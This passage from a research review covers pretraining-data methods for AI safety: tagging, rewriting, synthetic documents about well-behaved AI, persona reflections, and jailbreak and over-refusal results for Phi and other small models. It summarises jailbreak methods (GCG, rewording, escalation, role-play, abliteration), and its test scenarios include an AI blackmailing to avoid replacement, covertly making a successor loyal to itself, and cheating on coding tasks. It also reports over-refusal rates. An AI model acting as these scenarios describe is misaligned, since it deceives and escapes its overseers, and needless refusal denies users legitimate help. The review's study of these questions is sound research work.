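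The final drop could come from how SafeBeam makes the model write or from what the model learned. Pretraining with the tag does seem to matter, because attack success after the maths problems was about 30% when the team introduced the tag only in post-training. But anyone who downloads the weights can turn SafeBeam off.

General ability hardly changed. The average over nine benchmarks was 42.8% for the raw corpus and 42.9% with everything except the tag, although trivia scores fell from 35.2% to 33.3%.

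These results are good evidence that refusals learned in pretraining survive later fine-tuning better than refusals learned only in post-training. They are weaker evidence that cleaner text improves a model's character, because the refusal dialogues closely resemble what developers use in post-training.

### Does SafeLM refuse too much?

A model can also resist attacks by refusing nearly everything. Maini and colleagues checked for this with 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and found no increase in refusals, although their introduction mentions a modest drawback. In 2026, Minder and colleagues tested SafeLM again on two other sets of harmless requests, and it refused 33.2% of them. Their own models of the same size refused between 13.6% and 17.2%, despite having a tenth as much pretraining.

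They then applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model. Over-refusal fell to 17.3%, about the same as in their other models, but attack success rose. So the rewritten pretraining text doesn't by itself make a model refuse a third of harmless requests.

The simplest explanation is that some of SafeLM's resistance to attack came from a general tendency to refuse. Alternatively, the new post-training may have been a poor fit for the base model. SafeLM's original post-training included tagged examples so that the model would remember what the tag meant, and without them it may have lost some of what it had learned about harmful text. In either case, SafeLM's low attack success rate depends on both its post-training and its corpus.

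### Keeping the text and labelling it

SafeLM's tag builds on an older idea. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored each sentence of a corpus with a toxicity classifier and put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it. An ordinary model learns to predict sentence xᵢ from the sentences before it. Theirs also saw the labels c:

p(xᵢ | c₁, x₁, …, cᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

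The team generated text by starting from the "good" token. The model had still learned vocabulary and facts from the bad sentences, but it predicted such sentences only after the other token.

The models were tiny, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Labelling cut the average toxicity score of their output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The team ran similar tests on leaks of personal data and on badly formatted code. Deletion also worked well in all three tests, but it damaged general ability more than any other method in the personal data and code tests.

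Labelling worked better the earlier in training it began. On personal data, where lower scores are better, the model with labels throughout scored 0.0013. Models with labels from halfway through training or only in the last tenth scored 0.0018 and 0.0023. When another language model wrote prompts to provoke leaks, it took ten rounds to raise the fully labelled model's score to the level a late-labelled model reached after one round. Scores were still rising after the tenth round, so labelling slowed the attack but did not stop it.

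Deleting harmful text worked well for Korbak and colleagues but badly in SafeLM, probably because the tests differ. Korbak and colleagues measured how much bad text a model writes. For SafeLM, Maini and colleagues measured whether an assistant refuses harmful requests, which requires it to recognise the harm first.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) puts the label after each segment instead of before it. A small safety classifier marks the segment as safe or identifies the type of harm, and an unsafe label comes with a token that ends the text. The model learns to label its own writing this way and to stop after an unsafe passage, so it doesn't need a special search like SafeBeam. But it has already written the passage by then, so a developer would have to hold back each segment until the model has labeled it.

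All these labels share a weakness: they sit in the same stream of text that an attacker can write to. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, set out the problem as follows. Let f be the kind of text in progress, such as an encyclopedia entry or a forum thread. A normal model must infer f from the context:

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, f) × p(f | context), summed over f

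Whoever writes the context controls the last factor. If f reaches the model by another route, the attacker loses that lever.

Their 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, takes f from a separate encoder, which the main network can read but can't write to. The labels are also far more detailed than "good" and "bad". The team ran the corpus through one of Google's Gemma 3 models and a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features. They discarded features that were hard to interpret, very rare or nearly always active, and condensed the rest into 844 units, each of which can be marked present or absent in the next segment. They also spliced documents together so that the earlier text would be a poor guide to what came next and the model would learn to rely on the encoder. If nobody sets the units, the model predicts them itself.

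The team steered models to express a chosen concept while an attacker added text to make them stop. The first attacker was a language model that proposed up to eight additions per concept. Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its original concept score when the team set the units from examples, and 88% when it set them from a one-sentence description. Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, which were instructed in the prompt to express the concept, kept 26% and 19%.

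Much of that gap may come from training on steered conversations, whether or not the model has a separate channel. Pythia-2.8B, a model of ordinary design, kept 85% after the team fine-tuned it on such conversations. However, a stronger attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, broke 21 of 47 concepts in the fine-tuned Pythia but only 2 of 37 in Mancelle-3B. A smaller version of Mancelle, with 412 million parameters, also held up better than a matched ordinary model, scoring at least 1.25 out of 2 under attack, against at most 0.83.

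Labelling enough text to avoid repetition would take about half as much computing as pretraining, so Castillo and colleagues reused 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. They attribute Mancelle-3B's slightly lower benchmark scores to this repetition. On MMLU, a broad exam, it scored 35.0%, against 38.6% for Pythia. The channel gives little protection against an attacker who can alter the model's internal activity directly. The team didn't test whether the channel helps a model refuse harmful requests, so it can't yet be compared with SafeLM.

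### When should the intervention begin?

Korbak's results suggest starting safety interventions as early as possible, but experiments with SafeLM's data gave less clear results. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model's training data included SafeLM's rewritten pages, refusals and tags from the start. Two others used only safe pages for the first 20% or 60% of training, then added the same material. A fourth used only safe pages throughout.

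With ordinary generation, the models that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest before and after post-training. The model that never switched was the least safe base model. After fine-tuning on maths problems, switching at around 20% worked best.

With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the tag means. A simple classifier could also separate safe from harmful text more cleanly in that model's internal activity. But the models that switched at 20% or 60% resisted GCG attacks much better with SafeBeam than the one that had the additions from the start. Without SafeBeam, timing made no noticeable difference to GCG resistance.

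A later start also means less safety text in total. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety text didn't consistently make models safer, so timing must matter too. But an intermediate amount could work best, as it did with 4chan text, and that would produce the same pattern. A better test would keep the amount fixed and vary only when the text appears.

The experiment also had no model trained on the raw corpus, so although it shows that safe pages alone are worse than safe pages with SafeLM's additions, it doesn't show that deleting unsafe pages is worse than keeping them. The main evidence for that claim is the five-point difference in the original SafeLM study.

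Starting early didn't make the models less capable. Trivia scores were 12.7% with additions from the start and 6.0% with safe pages only, whereas adding rewritten pages slightly lowered trivia scores in the original study. Models that started earlier also complied slightly more often with everyday requests under ordinary generation. Those requests weren't designed to look harmful, so they are a much easier test than the ones on which SafeLM did badly.

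### Which method suits which problem?

Deletion works best for material that a model should not produce and doesn't need to recognise. For example, a model doesn't need to memorise real people's addresses to know that it shouldn't reveal them. Dangerous technical knowledge may also be worth deleting. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) favours filtering it out while post-training safeguards remain weak, but treats filtering for character as a separate problem. For character, adding text has worked better than deleting it. *Alignment Pretraining* found that adding documents about well-behaved AI helped more than removing discussion of misaligned AI, and Minder and colleagues found that moral reflections protected against jailbreaks better than filtering did.

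Rewriting makes most sense when a page contains knowledge worth keeping and the developer plans to release the weights, since its benefits don't depend on a special generation method that a user could turn off. It needs a generator model that gets facts right and doesn't treat harmless things, such as sunglasses, as harmful. In SafeLM, rewriting worked much better alongside explicit refusals.

Labelling keeps the most information, and with SafeBeam it gave the lowest attack success of any method here. It suits developers who run the model on their own servers and so control how it generates text. It is a poor defence for open-weight models, and its effectiveness is limited by the accuracy of the classifier that assigns the labels.

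phi-4's training mix is closer to deletion than to SafeLM's full recipe. On this evidence, such a model should write little abuse of its own accord. Its ability to refuse harmful requests would have to come mostly from post-training, and a round of harmless fine-tuning could wear that away, as it did in the SafeLM team's model trained on raw text.

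## Does adding synthetic text about well-behaved AI help?

Much of what people write about AI concerns machines that lie, escape or kill. A model that learns from this text how an AI assistant behaves may start to behave that way itself, which is known as self-fulfilling misalignment. The obvious remedy is to generate text about well-behaved AI with another model and add it to the corpus. Researchers have tried this in two sets of controlled runs and on one larger model at OpenAI.

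### Fifteen million documents about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then midtrained on 50 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total and showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

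The team started with the test questions. They gave articles, essays and podcast transcripts about AI risk to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked it for situations in which an AI could misbehave. Each question offers two actions, and the bad one would serve almost any selfish goal. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' specification or make it loyal to the AI's own values while it appears to follow the specification.

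This produced 2,671 questions. For each one, other models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and behaves well, and about as many in which it behaves badly. The documents included research papers, news reports, lectures, science fiction and film plots, and they explained why the AI rejected the alternative. They totaled nearly 15 million documents and 11 billion tokens. Claude wrote another 1,503 questions based on a textbook. The team had no documents written for these, to test whether any effect carried over to new situations.

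The filter was crude. It removed any document that contained a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "RLHF", or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, which the team replaced by repeating other documents. In the midtraining text, it flagged a report on a public meeting about military AI and a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course.

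The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last two rows come from extra models that were trained on the synthetic documents only during midtraining. For the post-trained results, the team told each model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training text | Base model, main questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, main questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
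|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Negative documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Positive documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Negative documents in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% | 38% |
| Positive documents in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% | 13% |

Adding positive documents worked much better than filtering, and the improvement was about as large on the held-out questions. Combining the two methods helped the base model a little more, but most of the extra benefit disappeared in post-training.

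A model that guesses would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% is little evidence that it is misaligned. This model was also the most likely to favour an option because of its position. A model that always picks the first option would score 50%, because the team averaged over both orders. Part of the gap between 45% and 31% may therefore reflect the ordinary model's lack of a consistent preference rather than bad examples on the web. The 67% result with late negative documents is well above chance, so it is better evidence that stories about bad AI do harm.

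### After post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 preference pairs. The model trained on positive documents still made far fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model, 9% against 34%. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 13% and 35%. By that measure, post-training had made the positive model slightly worse than its base model. Tice and colleagues attribute this to their safety examples, which mostly concerned misuse by people, such as toxic requests, rather than deception by the AI.

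Surprisingly, the model that had negative documents throughout chose the misaligned action only 21% of the time after post-training, much less than the ordinary model. The team compares this with the 4chan experiments, in which models trained on toxic text were easier to steer away from it. But when negative documents appeared only in midtraining, the model chose the misaligned action 42% of the time after post-training, more than the ordinary model. Bad examples may help a model learn what to avoid if it sees them early enough, with midtraining alone leaving too little time before post-training.

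That explanation is tentative because the team could not account for another change in the same model. Its misaligned choices fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of negative documents had not changed. Each model was also trained only once, at a cost of about $35,000, so one of them could be unusual.

The team trained the finished models on another 1.9 million harmless conversations, consisting of Python code and multiple-choice questions, and the rates of misaligned choices stayed roughly the same. This is evidence against the elasticity theory of Ji and colleagues, which predicts that models drift back towards their pretraining behaviour. The model with negative documents throughout had plenty of room to drift, since its rate was 27% without the instruction and its base model's was 51%.

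Adding the positive documents modestly lowered the average score on seven benchmarks, from 49% to between 45% and 47%, depending on when in training the documents appeared. When they appeared throughout training, scores on easy science questions and everyday physical reasoning each fell by 11 points.

Models can reach similar scores on these questions without the documents. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, open models of about the same size that predate the documents, chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time under the same instruction. Both are much more capable than the team's models, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, a developer with better general training might see a smaller benefit from the documents than the team's drop from 34% to 9%.

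### Writing the assistant into the web

The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* describe AI from the outside. Minder and colleagues instead wrote the future assistant's reactions into ordinary web pages. Their method, Synthetic Persona Pretraining, starts from a constitution of 35 short articles on subjects such as dignity, honesty and power. A generator model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, reads the first part of a page and writes a short first-person reflection, citing any article that applies.

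The team added reflections to 51 million documents, about 10% of the total. The average reflection was 53 tokens long, so reflections made up about 0.55% of the training text. Roughly half of the annotated text came from pages that SafeLM's classifier had scored 3 or higher for harm. The rest was a random sample of safer pages, so that the persona would not appear only next to harmful material. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked 975 pages with the top harm score, it judged 61% of them benign. Typical false positives included domain-name records and safety data sheets.

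The tenant's post about prawns can illustrate the method, using an invented reflection. Suppose the classifier flags the post and the randomly chosen insertion point falls just after "do it". The generator is given only the text up to that point and might write: "The prawns in the curtain rail make me wince. I understand the anger about the deposit, but telling other tenants to copy this means telling them to damage someone's home." The reflection would also cite article 6.1, which the team's instructions link to advocacy of illegal activity. It couldn't take account of "they deserve it", which comes later in the post. For a recipe, the instructions would call for one very short sentence noting that nothing is at stake.

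The training text now contains the start of the post, a special marker for the assistant, the reflection, and the end of the post. The model learns to predict both the tenant's words and the reflection. When it predicts "they deserve it", the reflection is hidden, and the remaining words keep the positions they would have had without the insertion. The model therefore still learns how a vindictive tenant talks, and separately how the assistant would respond to him. SafeLM's rewriting would have removed the tenant's way of talking.

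In post-training, each of the assistant's answers begins with the same marker. If a user asks how to get back at a landlord, the same generator model writes the example answer, following the same constitution and again including a first-person reflection.

### Early or late?

The team trained five versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, and five of a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion. At each size, one version had no intervention and one learned nothing from the harmful pages. The other three had reflections throughout pretraining, in midtraining, or in both. All five versions had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations.

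Early reflections changed the models' values more than late ones, which had little effect on their own. On a four-choice test of the constitution, the larger model scored 66.7% with reflections throughout pretraining and 55.2% without them.

A harder test used published dilemmas that the reflections did not target. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep taking it. Early reflections reduced risky choices by 18 percentage points in the larger model, while late reflections alone brought no such improvement. The advantage of early over late reflections grew from about 4 points in the smaller models to 19 in the larger ones. Models given early reflections also ranked truthfulness and justice as their highest priorities, while the others favoured learning and creativity, which the constitution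 does not mention.

The growth with scale is encouraging, but only two sizes were compared, and the larger models also had five times as much training text. Early and late reflections also differed in more than timing, because the late versions had a special final stage that computed its loss only on the reflections and ran for almost three times as many steps as the stage it replaced. The result reversed in one category of dilemma, where the model without reflections was the least likely to resist human attempts to modify it. Firmer values might make an assistant more likely to resist modification, which would be a serious drawback, but the reversal could be chance, since some categories had as few as 61 dilemmas.

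By contrast, all three versions with reflections resisted jailbreaks better than the two without, averaged over eight benchmarks. Reflections added late worked at least as well as those added early. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to reflections strengthens the refusals a model learns in post-training. Over-refusal was similar in all five versions, so it doesn't explain the added resistance. A developer worried only about jailbreaks could therefore add reflections late and leave most of pretraining unchanged.

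### Persona binding

Before post-training, early reflections barely affected the models' answers. At the end of pretraining, the larger model scored 52.1% on the constitution test with early reflections and 49.3% without them, a difference that chance could explain. On the dilemmas, the gap was 2.8 points. It grew to 18 points only after post-training connected the assistant to the character in the reflections. Minder and colleagues call this connection persona binding.

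To find out what makes binding work, the team kept the post-training prompts but replaced the persona's answers with the original ones from public datasets. Early reflections then lost their special benefit on the dilemmas. Jailbreaks also became more effective, with attack success rising from 12% to 39% against the model with both early and late reflections. Changing only the marker that opens the assistant's answers made little difference. Post-training answers evidently need to sound like the character from pretraining, so standard post-training of the base model loses much of the benefit.

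Another test gives cleaner evidence that the assistant retains something from the reflections. The team removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave the model prompts where that article applied. A model without reflections never cited the article, while a model with early reflections cited it 21% as often as it did after full post-training, averaged over five articles. The model with reflections could only have learned of the article in pretraining.

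The team then tried to undo the training. They used abliteration, which removes the direction associated with refusal from a model's weights, and separately replaced the usual chat format with a plain one. Either change made every version easy to jailbreak, and the versions with reflections lost the most resistance. But the versions with early reflections kept their lead on the constitution test and the dilemmas.

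Ordinary further training had similar effects. After 60,000 examples of educational chemistry text, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Scores on the value tests also fell, but the early versions still scored higher. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the success rate back to about 2% and largely restored the other scores.

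A model can therefore have good values without refusing harmful requests. After abliteration, a model with early reflections is more likely than the comparison models to choose the honest option in a dilemma. But it will also help with a crime if a user asks, so deeper values of this kind do little to prevent misuse.

### Does the effect reach beyond the test?

Positive documents added late in training helped on the dilemmas in *Alignment Pretraining*, but reflections added late did not help on the dilemmas that Minder and colleagues used. One likely reason is that the documents describe the same kinds of situation as the questions, while the reflections comment on web pages. Text added late may teach a model what to do in a familiar kind of situation without changing what it does elsewhere.

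A larger experiment fits this explanation. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes tests of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. One positive document outlines a film in which an AI monitor chooses honesty over deception. A negative one is a news feature about an AI monitor that keeps quiet about a security flaw. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 positive documents, another on as many negative ones, and a third on neither. All three then had the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning. None had safety training, because it might have hidden the effect.

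On the original two-choice questions, the model trained on positive documents did best and the one trained on negative documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions. All three models chose the aligned action much more often than the earlier models did.

The effect was weaker on seven tests in which the model wrote its own answers. These included conversations adapted from real ChatGPT traffic and a scenario that gives the model an incentive to blackmail someone who plans to replace it. On five of the tests, models trained on positive and negative documents scored similarly. Those trained on positive documents did better on the blackmail test, while those trained on negative documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both scored at least as well as the model trained on neither.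 OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment made the subject more prominent in the models, regardless of how the AI in the documents behaved.

Agentic tests, in which models carry out tasks, showed no overall difference. They measured whether a model would secretly break rules, or cheat on coding problems it could not solve honestly. In most of the chat tests, reinforcement learning on maths and code progressively improved alignment and had a larger effect than the documents.

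These are the most realistic tests of the method, and they are strong evidence against expecting brief training on such documents to make an agent trustworthy. They are weaker evidence about early intervention, because OpenAI used only about 340 million tokens, a small part of the original set, and used them only after pretraining. The reflections changed models' values only when they appeared from the start.

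The similarity between documents and questions also makes the original drop to 9% less impressive. The held-out questions only partly solve this problem, because the same model wrote them in the same format about the same kinds of risk. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the resemblance may be the main reason their documents worked. Long stories about kind AI, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, did much worse than the scenario documents. The positive documents had little effect on answers to a questionnaire about broad personality traits such as openness and agreeableness.

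Anthropic had more success getting good behaviour to generalise. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test raised the test score but did not improve results on separate audits. The scenario documents may have the same weakness.

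Multiple-choice results are also hard to interpret, because a model can know which answer is good without being disposed to act on it. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action on under 1% of the questions in *Alignment Pretraining* when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and on 99% when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the questions have clear answers, but it also means that a model could score perfectly just by recognising what an assistant ought to say.

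Researchers have few other ways to test small models. The ones Minder and colleagues trained often hedged or refused when asked to discuss a dilemma freely, and when asked to answer with a single letter, they picked whichever came first about 95% of the time. The team therefore changed the order of the options and added up the probabilities the model gave to each. This is a sound way to measure a preference, but it doesn't show whether a model would hide fabricated drug results if it had access to the files.

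The benefits of synthetic documents may also fade with further training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that associate helpful AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on free-form questions about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on example conversations instead. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the conversations, so the difference may not be due to format. Training on the documents also increased compassion towards people, but the model's advantage over the other model disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. Effects in *Alignment Pretraining* survived far more training than that, perhaps because they came from millions of documents instead of a few thousand.

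### Could a model come to distrust the documents?

A capable model might also recognise that the documents are fabricated. The forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that this could make the model resent its developers. Language models are good at inferring where a text came from, and synthetic stories about honest AI would stand out because nothing else in the corpus mentions them, whereas people review, quote and argue about a real novel. The post cites work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues in which models learned to judge the quality of a document and gave less weight to poor ones.

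The next step in the argument is more speculative. A model that has learned that its developers invented part of its picture of the world needs a character that fits this knowledge. One such character from fiction is the child who discovers that its parents taught it a false version of the world, and rebels. A model that adopted this character might deceive its developers. The writer would rather use honest material, such as a constitution that states principles without making claims about how AI systems have behaved.

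One commenter replied that there was no empirical evidence for this, and that developers could simply tell the model what the stories are for. The commenter also cited Slocum and colleagues (2025), who found that a source's apparent reliability made little difference to whether a model absorbed beliefs from synthetic documents. Another commenter doubted that a model would know enough about its situation during pretraining to notice the documents. If it remembered them later, it would have no obvious reason to single them out from all the other synthetic text it had seen.

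The writer conceded that the evidence for the argument was weak, but pointed out that Slocum and colleagues also found that beliefs contradicting basic knowledge were fragile, and that the model represented them differently from what it really knew. Their training sets were also far smaller than the 11 billion tokens of documents about AI. The writer wondered whether the Phi models could show how large-scale synthetic text affects a model's beliefs.

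None of the experiments supports the idea that training a model on documents about well-behaved AI makes it rebel against their lessons. More plausibly, the model treats the documents as a genre and applies their lessons only to questions that resemble them. That would produce results much like OpenAI's, although using too few documents or doing heavy later training could too. The reflections are less likely to have this problem because they respond to real pages and don't report invented events. Most textbook prose is also meant to be true, so it contains fewer claims that a model might treat as false.

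### A small share of the corpus

In both sets of controlled runs, about 1% or less of the training text was synthetic, and most of the rest came from the web. By contrast, models wrote more than half of phi-4's training text. The controlled runs therefore test the effect of adding particular content, not of training on a mostly synthetic corpus.

These results suggest that the amount of synthetic text predicts a model's character poorly. Positive and negative documents from the same project, in the same forms and nearly the same quantity, pushed the base models' answers to the main questions in opposite directions. The closest comparison for a textbook corpus that contains little about AI may be the filtered model, which made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. But before post-training, it also gave more manipulative and callous answers on a personality test. The team explains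 this by saying that the model had learned little about how an AI should behave and so answered more at random.

Experiments on the smaller reflection models also give little reason to expect textbook prose alone to help much. When Minder and colleagues replaced the reflections with short summaries of the pages, which are closer to textbook text, scores on the constitution test were about the same as with no intervention. Reflections on benign pages alone worked less well than reflections on both benign and harmful pages. The reflections' effect on the constitution test also nearly vanished when the model no longer learned to predict the harmful pages themselves. The differences between these small models were modest, but they suggest that reflections work best alongside harmful text, which textbook corpora leave out.

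## Are textbook-trained models harder to jailbreak, and do they refuse well?

Microsoft's developers hoped early on that textbook data would make a model safer as well as more capable. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, they attributed phi-1.5's lower toxicity to the absence of web text, although phi-1.5 was a base model with no refusal training.

"Textbooks Are All You Need II" describes a test of three models on 86 prompts written to provoke toxic text, with the answers graded by hand. phi-1.5 passed on 47 prompts and failed on 34. Llama2-7B failed on 54 and Falcon-7B on 50, and both passed on fewer than 20. One prompt began a story told by an AI that has just become self-aware. Falcon-7B continued it with a plan to kill humans, while phi-1.5's continuation turned into a lesson on how people understand one another's thoughts. But Llama2-7B, which was trained on web text as Falcon-7B was,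 only had the AI wonder what it was made of.

The team that built phi-1.5 also wrote the prompts and graded the answers. The hand-graded results compare phi-1.5 with Llama2-7B and Falcon-7B, which differ from it in size and many other ways. They leave out phi-1.5-web-only, the team's variant trained without synthetic text. Including it would have come much closer to isolating the effect of the corpus.

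Writing less toxic text is also different from refusing harmful requests. The XSTest benchmark contains 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that a sensible assistant should answer. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) reports that Phi-2, the next model in the series and also a base model, refused 1.5% of the harmful requests.

### The break-fix cycle

Microsoft taught Phi-3 to refuse harmful requests through repeated rounds of attack and repair, which it called a "break-fix" cycle. In each round, the developers assembled safety data, partly from public datasets whose answers GPT-4 had rewritten. They mixed this with general examples for fine-tuning and preference training, then ran benchmarks to choose the most promising versions. A separate red team tried to get harmful content out of those versions, and the developers used its findings to decide what data to add in the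 next round.

The red team imitated two kinds of user. One asked directly for harmful content, in a single message or over several turns. The other disguised requests with simple encodings, used publicly known jailbreaks, or escalated gradually from harmless questions. The team used GPT-4 to write the attacker's messages in some of the longer conversations, and people checked the automatic scores.

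After several rounds of red-teaming, the Phi-3 models produced 75% less harmful content on average in response to the red team's prompts. Microsoft plotted the rates before and after for each type of harm, and warned that these rates overstate everyday risk because the red team designed the prompts to elicit harm. The drop may also overstate how well the method works, since the developers wrote some of the training data to fix problems that the same team had reported.

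Even so, models with heavily filtered and partly synthetic pretraining text produced about four times as much harmful content before the cycle as after it. This is not surprising, because a model that can write a polite email from a bank can also write a phishing email, even if its corpus never contained one. Microsoft didn't put a web-trained model through the same cycle, so the result doesn't rule out that the corpus helped. A web-trained model might have started out worse or needed more rounds.

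After the cycle, Phi-3.5-MoE, a later and larger model, usually refused direct requests for harmful content and withstood common jailbreaks in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. But role-play over several turns got it to produce violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages.

### What does a good refusal require?

Suppose a tenant whose landlord has deducted money from the deposit asks an assistant how to hide prawns in the landlord's curtain rail. To refuse well, the assistant must recognise a plan to damage someone's home, although the request contains no alarming words. It must also distinguish this from similar but harmless requests, such as how to get the smell of rotten prawns out of a curtain rail. And it should explain how to dispute the deduction, because a bare refusal doesn't help the tenant recover the money.

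Attack success rates mostly test whether a model recognises harm and acts on it, and over-refusal rates test whether it can tell harmful requests from harmless lookalikes. Neither is enough to rank two models, as these invented numbers illustrate:

| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 5% | 15% |
| Over-refusal | 30% | 5% |
| Harmful answers to 100 jailbreak attempts | 5 | 15 |
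| Needless refusals of 1,000 harmless requests | 300 | 50 |

Model A prevents ten harmful answers at the cost of 250 needless refusals. If each harmful answer costs H and each needless refusal costs R, Model A is better when:

10 × H > 250 × R, or H > 25 × R

Blocking a harmful answer easily justifies more needless refusals if the answer is instructions for a weapon, but probably doesn't if it is a rude limerick. It also depends on who uses the model. With only ten jailbreak attempts for every 1,000 harmless requests, a harmful answer would have to be 250 times as bad as a needless refusal to justify the trade-off. Attack success rate and over-refusal rate have to be considered together, because a model can get a perfect score on the first by refusing everything and on the second by answering everything.

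Even two figures together don't measure how harmful the answers are. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that an automatic judge scores an answer against a written criterion rather than by whether it would help anyone do harm.

Phi-3 had trouble with harmless lookalikes. These are Microsoft's XSTest results:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
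| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small (7B) | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Mistral (7B) | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma (7B) | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama-3 Instruct (8B) | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Llama-3 refused slightly more of the harmful requests than Phi-3-medium, and only a fifth as many of the harmless ones. Microsoft's comment that Llama-3 "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium understates Llama-3's advantage. However, Phi-3-small and Gemma made a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, despite their different corpora.

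### Small Phi models and their rivals

Independent tests cover more attacks. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) tests 59 small models on 70 harmful questions, using 12 methods that include asking the question directly. The table shows attack success rates for some of the models. The second method has another model reword the request until it works. The third combines a long, elaborate prompt with a suffix found by automated search, and the fourth starts with harmless conversation and escalates.

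| Model | Simply asking | Rewording | Prompt and suffix | Escalation | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 14% | 74% | 87% | 37% | 33.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 20% | 63% | 83% | 41% | 36.1% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 14% | 37% | 33% | 54% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27% | 73% | 89% | 49% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% | 73% | 70% | 39% | 40.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11% | 54% | 83% | 43% | 38.4% |
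| SmolLM-1.7B | 71% | 83% | 23% | 36% | 58.5% |

The Phi models were somewhat harder to jailbreak on average. Phi-3-mini's lead over Llama-3.2-3B was about six points, but it disappeared against the two strongest attacks in the table.

Phi-4-mini is the best case for a benefit from textbooks, because it had the lowest average in the table and its corpus reuses phi-4's synthetic data. But its improvement over Phi-3.5-mini was uneven. Rewording and the long prompt with a suffix worked far less often, while escalation and the token-string attack GCG worked more often (GCG rose from 46% to 59%). In a separate experiment, Wang, He and colleagues fine-tuned three other small models to resist the attack with a long prompt and suffix. That attack's success rate fell to zero, but escalation worked almost as well as before. Phi-4-mini's results look more like the effect of safety training against particular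 attacks than of a generally gentler character.

SmolLM-1.7B was also trained largely on educational text, yet it answered 71% of plainly harmful questions. Its small size can't be the main reason, since Qwen2-1.5B answered only 10%. Evidently, training on educational text doesn't make a model refuse harmful questions without suitable post-training.

Some models have low attack success rates because they are less capable. Gemma-3-270M, one of the smallest models in the study, averaged 20.1%, lower than any Phi model. Wang, He and colleagues found that weaker models often lose track of a complicated prompt and answer irrelevantly. This may also explain why, in *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025), attacks seeking help with malicious activities succeeded 10.7% of the time against Phi-2 and 21.4% against GPT-4, even though Phi-2 refuses almost nothing. Phi-2 may often have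 failed to write anything harmful enough to count as a success.

A smaller test found no difference between models of similar size. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports results for 94 prompts collected from forums, code repositories and research papers. Of these, 71% worked against Qwen3 1.7B, but none worked against the larger Phi-3 3.8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B or Gemma 3 4B. Because all four larger models resisted every prompt, the test can't show whether training on textbooks helps.

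### phi-4 and gpt-oss on new prompts

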